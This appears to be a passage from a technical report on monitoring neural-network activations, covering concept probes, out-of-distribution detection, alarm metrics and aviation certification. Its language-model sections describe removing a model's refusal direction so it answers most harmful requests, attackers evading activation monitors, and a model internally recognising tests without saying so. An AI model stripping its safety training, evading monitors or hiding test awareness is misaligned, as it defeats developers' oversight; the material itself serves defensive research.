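Engineers can test whether the output depends on a represented concept by changing that concept in the activations and measuring the effect on the output. Subtracting 0.1 from h1 and adding 0.2 to h2 moves the activations in the direction of the probe's weights, to (0.4, 0.3, 0). This raises the brightness reading from 1.7 to 2.2 but leaves y at 1.1. By contrast, lowering h1 from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces y from 1.1 to 0.5. The output therefore depends on the difference between x1 and x2, which h1 represents, but not on brightness.

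Schwalbe recommends TCAV, an established method, for such questions. TCAV reports the share of a class's images for which a very small step along the concept vector raises the output for that class. In the example network, the score is 0% for brightness and 100% for h1. TCAV counts only whether the output rises, so even a negligible rise on every image gives a score of 100%.

The result of a larger change depends on how engineers make it. Raising only h2, from 0.1 to 0.35, also lifts the brightness reading to 2.2, but it increases y by 0.25 because it changes x1 + x2 as well. An engineer who tried only this change would wrongly conclude that the network uses brightness. Some changes create activations that no input can produce, such as the point (0.2, 0.1, 0.3) from the previous section.

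Tests on language models suggest that a concept represented in a model's layers can affect its behavior, but may not. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested a Llama model before and after the direction associated with refusing harmful requests was removed from its weights. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 57% to 93%, which suggests that the original model used this direction. Another Llama variant, fine-tuned to refuse less, answered 97% of harmful requests even though its activations still clearly separated them from harmless ones in every layer that Messenger examined.

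### Comparing a language model with its stored baseline

Messenger's method is intended to detect such changes before a company starts using a downloaded model. Comparing the files is not enough, because legitimate quantisation changes them too. The activation fingerprints described earlier check which model processed a particular text, whereas this method checks whether a model still has the internal structure that safety training normally creates. It works as follows:

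1. Write 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests that the model should refuse. The prompts in a pair have similar wording. For example, one asks how to build an explosive device at home and the other how to build a birdhouse.
2. Run the prompts through the model and save the activations at the last token, in layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth.
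3. In each layer, subtract the average activations for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is the concept's direction.
4. Measure how far each prompt's activations lie along this direction, calculate the separation between the two groups, and keep the layer where it is largest.

The formula for the separation is:

separation = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / σ_pooled

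Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts along the direction, and σ_pooled is the standard deviation within the groups. If the averages are 6 and 2 and both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the separation is 4.

A separation above 3.5 passes, 2.0 to 3.5 gives a warning, and anything below 2.0 is critical. If a trusted copy of the model is available, the tool also compares the new measurements with its stored baseline. The cosine similarity between the two directions must be above 0.8, and the separation must differ by less than 20%.

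Messenger tested 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and measured how many of 20 harmful requests each one answered. The separations in the table are for harmful content.

| Models | Separation | Result | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard chat models | 4.55–8.37 | Pass | 5–57% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.39 | Critical | 95% |
| Two base models, before chat training | 0.48–0.69 | Critical | 75–88% |
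| Two models trained on data without refusals | 1.32–1.38 | Critical | 82–95% |
| Llama model with refusal direction removed | 3.33 | Warning | 93% |
| Gemma model edited for the same purpose | 4.54 | Pass | 100% |
| Llama model fine-tuned to refuse less | 5.45 | Pass | 97% |

The thresholds flagged six of the eight models that answered at least 75% of the harmful requests, and none of the others. The result for Mistral is useful because it is labelled as an ordinary chat model. But passing doesn't mean a model is safe, since two standard models that passed answered 57% of the requests. Across all 14 models, the correlation between separation and the share of requests answered was −0.55, so separation accounts for only about 30% of the variation.

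Messenger chose the thresholds using these same models. When he recalculated them for each model with that model left out, 10 of the 14 results matched the model's category. In two of the four mismatches, the method flagged the model more severely than its category suggested, and both models answered more than 90% of the harmful requests. The other two mismatches were the modified models that passed.

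Sixteen pairs of prompts also leave a lot of uncertainty. When Messenger repeatedly resampled the pairs, 62% of the 95% confidence intervals included the pass mark of 3.5. The highest separation, 8.37, was above its interval of 3.64 to 7.95. He attributes this to an upward bias, because the method fits the direction to the same prompts it uses to measure separation. However, both base models scored below their intervals, so the error is not always upward. Messenger recommends using the lower end of the interval, but then only two of the seven models sold as ordinary chat models would pass.

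Comparison with the baseline clearly detected the edited Llama model, with a direction similarity of 0.55 and a 41% drop in separation. The result for the edited Gemma model is less convincing. Messenger counts it as detected because the similarity fell as low as 0.70 in some layers. In the layer with the largest separation, however, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, both within the stated limits. Whether the Gemma model fails therefore depends on which layers are compared.

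Quantisation caused much smaller changes. Storing one Llama model with 4 bits per number changed its separation by at most 4.4%, so the 20% limit allows for ordinary compression. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds per model. Messenger recommends also testing the behaviour of every model that passes.

### Activation monitors in production

Developers also use probes to monitor deployed language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper's findings shaped the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

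The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations in one middle layer by learned weights and averages the results over the prompt. Probes trained on short prompts became unreliable on long ones. Training on long prompts would have helped, but would have taken more than ten times the computing resources. Kramár and colleagues developed MultiMax, which uses several sets of weights and adds up the highest token score from each. It improved results on long prompts without being trained on them.

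The task is difficult because a request to attack a system can closely resemble a request to protect it. A second language model can judge such cases better, but using it for every request could double the running cost. Kramár and colleagues therefore use two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, accept the request.
- If it is at or above the upper threshold, flag the request.
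- If it is in between, ask a language model to decide.

The best probes were about as accurate as a language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two, with the language model consulted on 8% of requests, gave a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The error measure gave most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests, so these results do not show that the system catches nearly every attack.

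Kramár and colleagues monitored only the user's input. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) extends monitoring to the model's output, with a probe that scores each token as the model generates it, so the system can intervene before the answer is complete. The study covers three obstacles to wider use: limited accuracy, the difficulty of finding the harmful part of a long session, and overhead. To improve accuracy, it replaces the linear probe with a small recurrent network, which takes earlier tokens into account.

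Probes need little computation, but overhead is still an obstacle because the software running the model must make its activations available for every token without slowing down. Messenger's tool, for example, has to switch off one of vLLM's speed optimisations to read them.

Attackers can evade activation monitors, and the improvements to the Gemini probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

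Interest in these monitors has nevertheless grown. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team turned from explaining networks completely to solving practical safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text may reveal less about why they act as they do.

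A probe can find only the concept that engineers trained it to detect. Anthropic has also developed tools that do not need a list of concepts in advance. One of these, the Jacobian lens, uses a linear map at each layer to read out the concepts represented there. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present a version that more reliably finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they describe their results as preliminary.

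*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for translating activations into ordinary sentences. One language model describes an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so.

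Good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, because training does not directly reward truthfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. There is often no time for such checks while a monitor is operating, and its mistakes may go unnoticed.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) states that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Lindsey says it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

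## Choosing layers and thresholds, and measuring alarm quality

Before engineers can use a monitor, they have to decide which layers it checks and how unusual an activation must be to raise an alarm. They also need to measure how often the monitor misses a problem and how often it raises a false alarm.

### Why many monitors watch a late layer

Layers near the output are often small, which keeps the reference record small. They also group inputs in a way that is more relevant to the network's answer. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that early layers mostly preserve distances between raw inputs, so images with similar pixels are close together, whereas in late layers images are close if the network treats them alike.

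Another reason to check late layers is that errors travel forward. *EPSILON* (2025), a paper on handling hardware faults, notes that early convolutional layers are often the most sensitive to faults and that faults there spread through the network. A check near the output can therefore catch many faults that started much earlier. Late layers may also react more strongly to unfamiliar inputs. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that intermediate layers are less sensitive to changes in the data than the last hidden layer. Although that stability helps with classification under new conditions, it is a drawback in a monitor that should detect the change.

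Monitoring only one late layer still misses some problems. In the example network, a monitor on h1, h2 and h3 cannot detect a fault in the calculation of y. Noise or blur may also be easier to detect in early layers, before the network discards details that its output does not need.

### Experiments with several layers

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, calculated the same score at every layer of a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the output with the best hidden layer and with combinations of all layers. The table gives the AUROC for near and far unfamiliar images.

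| Values used | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| Best hidden layer, chosen from the test results | 90.3% | 96.0% |
| All layers, nearest neighbours | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 66.5% | 87.6% |

Monitoring some hidden layer always worked better than monitoring the output, but engineers would have needed the test results to know which layer to choose. Combining all the layers avoids that choice, but it gave worse results than using the output alone. Early layers worked well for blurred or noisy images, and later layers were usually best for new kinds of object.

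Choosing a few layers can work better than using all of them. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, studied seven families of image models and found that the final layer was usually the best single choice. They then averaged scores over several layers, using unlabelled familiar images to choose which layers to combine. For one version of CLIP, a model that links images with text, the average share of unfamiliar images that went undetected across four test sets fell from 42% to 31%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On one of those sets, however, the share rose from 37% to 46%. Ordinary image classifiers gained little from combining layers.

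Yahiaoui and colleagues found a similar trade-off with boxes. On CIFAR-100, monitoring four convolutional layers as well as the last hidden layer raised the AUROC for far images from 83.5% to 89.9%, but lowered it for near images from 79.6% to 76.2%.

Monitoring two well-placed layers can detect hardware faults and corrupted images almost as well as monitoring all of them. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* compares a monitor on all 75 convolutional layers of an object detector with one on two layers. Precision fell from 96.1% to 93.4% and recall from 98.4% to 96.7%. One of the two layers usually had to be near the end, because the monitor would otherwise miss faults in the last layers. The other belonged in the first half, where it helped distinguish corrupted images from memory faults.

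The small monitor added little to the running time of object detectors, but it added 10.7% to the running time of the image classifier ResNet-50 and 53.8% to that of AlexNet. These classifiers are smaller, so the same kind of check takes a larger share of the total time.

Extra layers can also add false alarms. If a monitor checks five layers, each with an independent false alarm rate of 1%, and raises an alarm when any of them looks unusual, its overall rate is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Engineers therefore need to set the threshold for the combined monitor rather than for each layer separately.

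### Setting a threshold on separate data

Engineers need three separate sets of data: one to build the reference record, one to set the threshold and one to test the finished monitor. They can't set the threshold on the data used to build the record, because those inputs match it unusually closely.

Suppose a team wants a false alarm rate of 1% and has 1,000 new, acceptable images. They score each image, sort the scores, and place the threshold just below the tenth highest. The actual false alarm rate could still easily be from about 0.5% to 1.7%, because ten images are a small sample of the unusual ones.

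A threshold based only on acceptable inputs does not take missed errors into account. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, therefore tested whether adding examples of possible problems helps. They set thresholds for 24 monitors and tested each against nine threats, including new kinds of object, blur and adversarial images. Thresholds worked best when set using familiar images and examples of the threat being tested. Adding a mixture of other threats was no better than using familiar images alone, and sometimes worse.

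The measure used to choose the threshold also matters. Dang and colleagues first used F1, which combines precision and recall, but in 116 of 864 experiments it led to a monitor that rejected every input. This can happen when most answers in the data are wrong. If 80% are wrong, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.89. The geometric mean of recall and the share of correct answers accepted avoids this problem because it is zero for such a monitor. Dang and colleagues recommend using this measure with only familiar data when engineers don't know which threats to expect.

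### Why reusing test data flatters a monitor

If engineers try many settings and report the best test result, part of that result is luck. Suppose they test 20 useless layers, each with a true AUROC of 50%, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the best layer will appear to reach almost 54%. Testing that layer on new data would show that it is no better than the others.

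Guglielmo and Masana used the test data to choose the best hidden layer in their table, and they present its result as an upper limit. They also used the test data to decide whether a high or a low score should count as unfamiliar, because unfamiliar images scored lower at some layers.

Reuse is less obvious in Arunan's study of spectral analysis. The detector learned from misclassified images in the CIFAR-10 validation set, training stopped when results on validation data no longer improved, and the reported AUROC also comes from validation images. The average AUROC of 79% may therefore overstate performance on new images. The AUROC also varied widely between training runs.

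More broadly, Dang and colleagues criticise the many studies that split their unfamiliar images in half, tuning the monitor on one half and testing it on the other. Although no image appears in both halves, the monitor has still been tuned on examples of the threat it will face. Their results show that this helps the monitor, so such studies probably overstate how well it would handle an unexpected threat.

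### Detection rate, false alarm rate, precision and AUROC

The example network illustrates the common measures. The table lists four inputs that the network assigns to class A and the total distance by which each input's activations fall outside the class A box. Suppose (0.95, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.6) really belong to class B.

| Input | Score | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.3) | 0 | Wrong |
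| (0.6, 0.1) | 0.1 | Right |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.2 | Right |
| (0.7, 0.6) | 0.5 | Wrong |

If the monitor raises an alarm for scores above 0.15, it flags the last two inputs:

- **Detection rate**, or recall, is the share of wrong answers that trigger an alarm: 1 of 2, or 50%.
- **False alarm rate** is the share of right answers that trigger an alarm: 1 of 2, or 50%.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that occur on wrong answers: 1 of 2, or 50%.

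Raising the threshold to 0.3 removes the false alarm. The detection rate stays at 50%, and precision rises to 100%.

A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under this curve. If every wrong answer is paired with every right answer, AUROC equals the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score. Here, one wrong answer scores 0.5, which is higher than both right answers, and the other scores 0, which is lower than both, so the wrong answer scores higher in two of the four pairs and the AUROC is 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, this monitor still catches half the errors without a false alarm, even though an AUROC of 50% normally means a score is useless.

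A detector with a respectable AUROC can also perform poorly at the thresholds engineers need. For near images on ImageNet-1K, the box score BBAS has an AUROC of 77.9%, but at the threshold that detects 95% of the unfamiliar images, it rejects 68% of the familiar ones.

A monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are justified, depends on how often the network is wrong. Suppose a monitor flags 60% of wrong answers and 3% of correct ones. If 10% of the network's answers are wrong, 69% of alarms are justified. If only 0.1% are wrong, the same monitor's precision drops to 2%. Precision measured on a test set with many errors is therefore a poor guide to precision on the road.

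### From a percentage to alarms per hour

A camera that takes 30 images per second produces 108,000 images an hour. At the false alarm rate of 0.125% that Cheng measured on the race track, a monitor would raise 135 false alarms an hour, and at the earlier rate of 0.62% it would raise about 670. To raise only one an hour, it would need a rate below 0.001%.

These alarms would cluster, because consecutive images are very similar. If low sun causes a false alarm in one image, it will probably cause another in the next. If each cause lasted two seconds, the 135 alarms would come from two or three episodes. The driver would be interrupted far less often than if the alarms were spread evenly, but for longer each time.

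Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the system react only after several alarms in a row. The next table shows how much the effect of requiring three in a row depends on whether alarms are independent. The last column assumes a 90% chance that a false alarm is followed by another in the next image.

| False alarm rate per image | Single alarms | Three in a row, independent | Three in a row, 90% persistence |
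|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 135 an hour | One in 4,700 hours | 11 an hour |
| 0.62% | 670 an hour | One in 39 hours | 54 an hour |

Multiplying the rates for single images treats the images as independent, so the result is far too optimistic if alarms persist from one image to the next. Engineers therefore need to test such a rule on continuous recordings.

The rule also delays the response and can miss brief problems. The third image arrives 67 milliseconds after the first, and a car at 108 km/h travels two metres in that time. If a monitor detects a hazard in 60% of images, independently, the chance that three given images all trigger an alarm is 22%. The chance that at least two of them do is 65%. At a false alarm rate of 0.125%, again assuming independence, a two-out-of-three rule would cause about one false reaction every three hours. No such rule helps if the hazard produces normal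 activations in every image.

### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

All these measures depend on what the monitor is supposed to detect. Many studies count an alarm as correct if the input came from a different data set, even if the network's answer was right. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor should detect wrong answers instead.

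Their first objection is that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10 images, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. It is hard to say whether such images are still familiar, but easy to check which answers are wrong. Their second objection is that even where the boundary is clear, unfamiliar inputs are not the same as misclassified ones. A network can correctly classify an unusually bright truck and misclassify an ordinary cat.

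To measure the difference, they simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs in 54 combinations of networks and data sets. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, which the network cannot classify correctly, the detector still typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because these occurred on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or adversarial, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

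The exact percentages depend on how many of the test images show unknown objects. Suppose a network misclassifies 7% of familiar images. In a test with 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 of unknown objects, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs catches 1,000 of the 1,070 errors, or 93%. With the same 1,000 familiar images but only ten of unknown objects, it catches ten of 80 errors, or 12.5%. Unfamiliar objects are likely to be rare in normal driving, so the second case is probably closer to reality, which strengthens the objection.

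There is still a good argument for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Engineers have little evidence about how a network behaves outside the conditions they tested, so a correct answer there may be luck. Stopping in such conditions is cautious, though some stops may turn out to be unnecessary. Even Ferreira and colleagues, who include all four researchers who wrote the 2022 paper, want tests to cover each type of unfamiliar input, since a monitor may work well for one type and badly for another.

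Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, treat the two targets as complementary. Three of them also worked on the 2022 paper, so this is a development of the original position rather than an independent reply. They propose three monitors:

- The first checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain.
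- The second checks whether the input resembles the training data, without using the network.
- The third looks for signs of a wrong answer in the network's activations or output.

They put activation monitors in the third group because an unusual activation may come from either an unfamiliar input or a mistake by the network.

One test of the idea used a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, the second checked simple image properties such as brightness, and the third drew boxes around activations in a late layer. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The rates below are derived from the published results.

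| Monitor | Errors detected | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Activation boxes | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Together, the monitors reduced the share of images with an undetected error from 20.2% to 10.5%, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced the share to 12%. Only the activation boxes were clearly better than chance. The figures somewhat understate the first monitor's value, because rejecting an image from outside the approved approach path may be right even if the network found the runway.

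The ranking reversed on corrupted images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, but the activation boxes caught only 6% of those errors. The image-property monitor caught them all by rejecting every image. With moderate frosted blur, the two monitors each caught only about 16% of errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the false alarm rates are still too high for safety-critical use.

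### Activation monitors compared with output monitors

The simplest alternative to an activation monitor is to check the network's confidence in its answer, which takes almost no extra computation. Yahiaoui and colleagues compared both kinds of monitor on the OpenOOD tests. The table gives the AUROC for far images, then near ones. SCALE adjusts the activations but takes its score from the output, while the last two methods measure distances between activations.

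| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 90.7 / 88.0 | 77.8 / 80.3 | 90.1 / 83.3 | 85.2 / 76.0 |
| SCALE | 86.4 / 84.8 | 81.4 / 81.0 | 94.0 / 84.8 | 96.5 / 81.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.0 / 90.6 | 82.4 / 80.2 | 93.2 / 81.6 | 90.2 / 71.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.7 / 84.2 | 69.4 / 58.7 | 74.7 / 61.9 | 74.3 / 55.4 |

Nearest neighbours beat output confidence for far images on all four data sets. For near images, they were better only on CIFAR-10 and clearly worse on the two ImageNet sets. SCALE was the best of the four methods on ImageNet-1K but had the lowest score for far images on CIFAR-10. BBAS matched or beat output confidence in every column, but its designers ran the comparison. Calculating the BBAS score added about 20% to the network's running time on CIFAR-100.

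Rankings also change with the type of network, so a published ranking is a poor guide to which monitor will work best on a different network. ASH, a method related to SCALE, had an AUROC of 95.7% for far images on a convolutional network trained on ImageNet-1K, but 52% and 45% on two transformers for the same task. Mahalanobis distance improved from 74% on the convolutional network to more than 91% on the transformers.

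These tests measure how well monitors detect unfamiliar images. The ranking changed again when Guérin and colleagues compared how well six monitors detected wrong answers. Henzinger and colleagues' boxes had the highest recall for wrong answers, but not for unfamiliar images. Leaving misclassified training images out of the record raised the boxes' average recall from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%.

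### What a test without misses can support

Suppose a monitor detects every error in a test. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, because the test may have been too small to include a miss. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

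p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Engineers can claim a miss rate below about 1% after 300 trials with no misses, or below 0.1% after 3,000. A single miss in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

Here n is the number of network errors on which the monitor was tested, not the total number of test images. If a network is wrong on 1% of images, engineers need about 30,000 images to obtain 300 errors. The trials must also be independent, and 300 consecutive images of the same pedestrian may amount to little more than one trial.

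The same formula applies to false alarms. To show that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm an hour at 30 images per second, engineers need about 324,000 independent images with no false alarms. A camera records that many images in three hours, but consecutive images are not independent. If the scene changes enough to give one independent image every ten seconds, the test takes 900 hours.

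The limit no longer holds if engineers adjust the monitor after a miss and repeat the test on the same data. It also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. If 3,000 trials include just 30 in fog, a test with no misses supports the claim that the miss rate is below 0.1% for the mixture, but only below about 10% for fog. If no trials included snow, the test supports no claim about snow.

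## How activation checks enter standards, test plans and safety cases

After engineers measure how often a monitor misses errors, they have to decide whether that rate is good enough. That depends on the safety requirements for the car or aircraft, and on the standards and guidance that regulators expect developers to follow. In its guidance, EASA asks for extensive tests of a network's inputs and outputs but sets no limits on the network's hidden activations, so engineers have to justify activation checks themselves.

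### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down from the requirements to the finished parts, then back up through the tests. EASA turns the V into a W for machine learning, because engineers verify the network twice, once after training and again after installation. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint study with a company that develops flight software, names the steps:

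1. Set the requirements for the system and for its machine learning part.
2. Collect and prepare the data.
3. Choose the network design and the training method, then train the network.
4. Verify the trained network.
5. Implement it on the target hardware.
6. Verify the installed network and integrate it into the system.
7. Check independently that the work on data and learning was adequate.
8. Verify the requirements from the first step.

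The two verification stages overlap, but the second involves the real hardware and sensors:

| Subject of the check | Trained network | Installed network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Measure it on the test data | Measure it again and explain any difference |
| Requirements | Test those that apply to the network alone | Test all of them, on the target hardware and with the sensors connected |
| Small disturbances, such as sensor noise | Test across the whole ODD | Repeat the tests |
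| Adverse conditions | Test edge cases, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial inputs | Test edge cases and unfamiliar inputs |
| Conversion | Not applicable | Show that it preserved the required properties |

If the trained network fails, engineers may have to change the data or the training. EASA warns that these changes can invalidate the test data, so engineers may need a new, independent test set.

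EASA also asks for tolerances when engineers compare the trained and implemented versions of a network, but these apply to the outputs, as in Valot and colleagues' work on semantics preservation. Quantisation can be part of training or implementation. If it changes the network's behaviour or performance, engineers have to treat it as part of training and verify its effects there. A change of number format during implementation is acceptable only if the results stay within the tolerances.

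### What the guidance leaves open about activations

The second issue of EASA's concept paper is guidance rather than law. It consists of objectives, which state what a developer should achieve, and "anticipated means of compliance", which suggest how. EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

None of the objectives in EASA's guidance for verifying the trained or installed network requires a check of hidden activations. Developers have to document their choice of activation functions, but that concerns the network's design rather than the values it computes. The guidance mentions pictures of activations, and inputs that activate a filter most strongly, as possible ways to explain a network, but EASA calls this material illustrative.

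Activation monitors could help with some of the objectives for operation. The system should be able to monitor three things:

- whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution
- whether its outputs stay within the specified performance limits
- whether its confidence in those outputs is high enough

Developers must also write requirements for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. An activation monitor is one way to meet them, but a check on image brightness or a separate model of the input data might also qualify. A developer who chooses an activation monitor has to show that it works for their system.

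Similarly, under the guidance on recording, investigators should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs after an incident, and the system should also record the results of the three kinds of monitoring. It need not store every hidden activation, because investigators can usually recompute them by running the recorded input through the same version of the network. Recomputing them would not reproduce a soft error, however, so engineers who want to investigate hardware faults have a reason to save the activations that triggered an alarm.

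EASA asks developers to measure how well their tests cover the requirements and the operational design domain (ODD), not the neurons. The tests should cover every combination of values for each pair of ODD parameters. Suppose a runway detector's ODD has three parameters (visibility, sun angle and distance), each divided into four ranges. The three pairs of parameters have 16 combinations each, or 48 in total. Each test covers three of these, so 16 well-chosen tests can cover them all, whereas covering every combination of all three parameters takes 64. The smaller set could miss a fault that occurs only with haze, low sun and a long distance together.

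### Aviation rules and standards in preparation

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

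EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers operations where the human user may be absent.

In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that evidence for AI assurance includes requirements, verification and validation, robustness tests, performance monitoring, version control and a clear link to the safety assessment. Activation checks could contribute to several of these, but EASA does not list them.

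The same paper discusses AI-based tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. If people rely on a tool's output in a safety-related activity without fully verifying it, they should qualify the tool by showing that it is reliable enough for that use. This could apply to a program like Ekka, which uses a language model to match the layers of two networks. A wrong match could hide a difference between the networks, so an aircraft developer would have to check the matches independently or qualify the tool.

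The industry standard ED-324/ARP6983, which the European body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International are writing together, remains unpublished as of early December 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the same month, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and examples of use are due in June 2027. Until the standard is published, developers who follow it are working from a draft that may change.

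### Documents for road vehicles and robustness

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including safety requirements, data, verification and validation, operation, and the argument that the finished system is safe. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish before there is agreement on a full standard. ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 is narrower and describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks.

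A general requirement for evidence or robustness is not a requirement for activation checks. For example, a formal verifier calculates limits for hidden neurons as steps in its proof, but engineers need not compare those limits with recorded activations. Developers who cite a document in support of an activation check should therefore identify the specific clause and say whether it contains a requirement or a recommendation.

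### Neuron coverage as a target for tests

Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests execute. This reveals little about a neural network, because almost any input runs all the code. In 2017, Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed an alternative in *DeepXplore*:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test turns on / all neurons

In the example network, the three class A training inputs turn on h1 and h2 but not h3, so coverage is 67%. The input (0.7, 0.6) turns on all three neurons (pattern 111) and reaches 100% on its own, so full coverage can come from very little testing.

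*DeepGauge*, from 2018, uses finer measures. One divides each neuron's range in the training data into k equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. In the four training inputs used earlier, h1 ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, h2 from 0.1 to 0.8 and h3 from 0 to 0.3. If k is 2, the three neurons have six sections in total. A test with (0.95, 0.3) reaches three of them, and adding (0.7, 0.4) reaches a fourth, so coverage rises from 50% to 67%.

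Another DeepGauge measure counts the neurons that tests push above or below their recorded range. A box monitor would raise an alarm for the same inputs. The two uses are compatible because testers want to know how the network behaves outside the recorded ranges, and a monitor is meant to warn when activations leave them.

DeepXplore found thousands of wrong answers by altering inputs until several networks for the same task disagreed, while also trying to activate new neurons. In 2019, Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that the altered inputs might have revealed these errors without any help from coverage. They found adversarial inputs throughout the small regions that the finer coverage measures define, while natural inputs were sparse there. In test sets of natural inputs, they found no strong correlation between coverage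 and the number of misclassified inputs. The paper was short and its experiments were preliminary.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea more directly by adding a term to existing attack algorithms that rewarded them for activating a wider range of neurons. Raising coverage this way produced test sets that found fewer defects, contained less natural-looking inputs, and spread the network's answers less evenly over the classes. This is strong evidence against using coverage as a goal when generating tests, although a different way of generating them might give different results.

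Yuan, Pang and Wang accepted much of this criticism in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2023). They set out eight requirements for a better measure and proposed one that assesses each layer as a whole, based on how widely its activations vary and how they vary together. The input (0.7, 0.6) would score zero by itself, because a single input has no variation. The new measure correlated significantly with the diversity of image and text test sets, and using it to guide changes to inputs exposed more varied errors.

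Diverse test inputs are useful, but testers still need correct labels to tell whether the network's answers are right. Engineers can reasonably use a layer-wise activation measure to find gaps in a test set, but a rule such as "90% of neurons covered" would be hard to defend as a condition for approval.

### A safety argument for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a car drives itself in a city at up to 50 km/h and uses a camera to detect pedestrians. An encounter occurs when a pedestrian is in the car's path. The next table sets out an argument, with invented figures, for using an activation monitor.

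| Part of the argument | Content | Evidence from outside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits a pedestrian whom the detector missed | Accident data and analysis of the whole vehicle |
| Requirement | In at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, the car reaches a missed pedestrian at more than 10 km/h | A decision about acceptable risk |
| Activation check | Late-layer activations leave their recorded boxes, or a probe finds a head or limb where the detector reports no person | Labels for people and body parts |
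| Acceptance limit | The monitor catches at least 60% of missed pedestrians in time and causes at most one unnecessary slowdown in ten hours | Braking tests and studies of following traffic |
| Evidence | Results from independent encounters and continuous recordings | A reliable record of where pedestrians really were |
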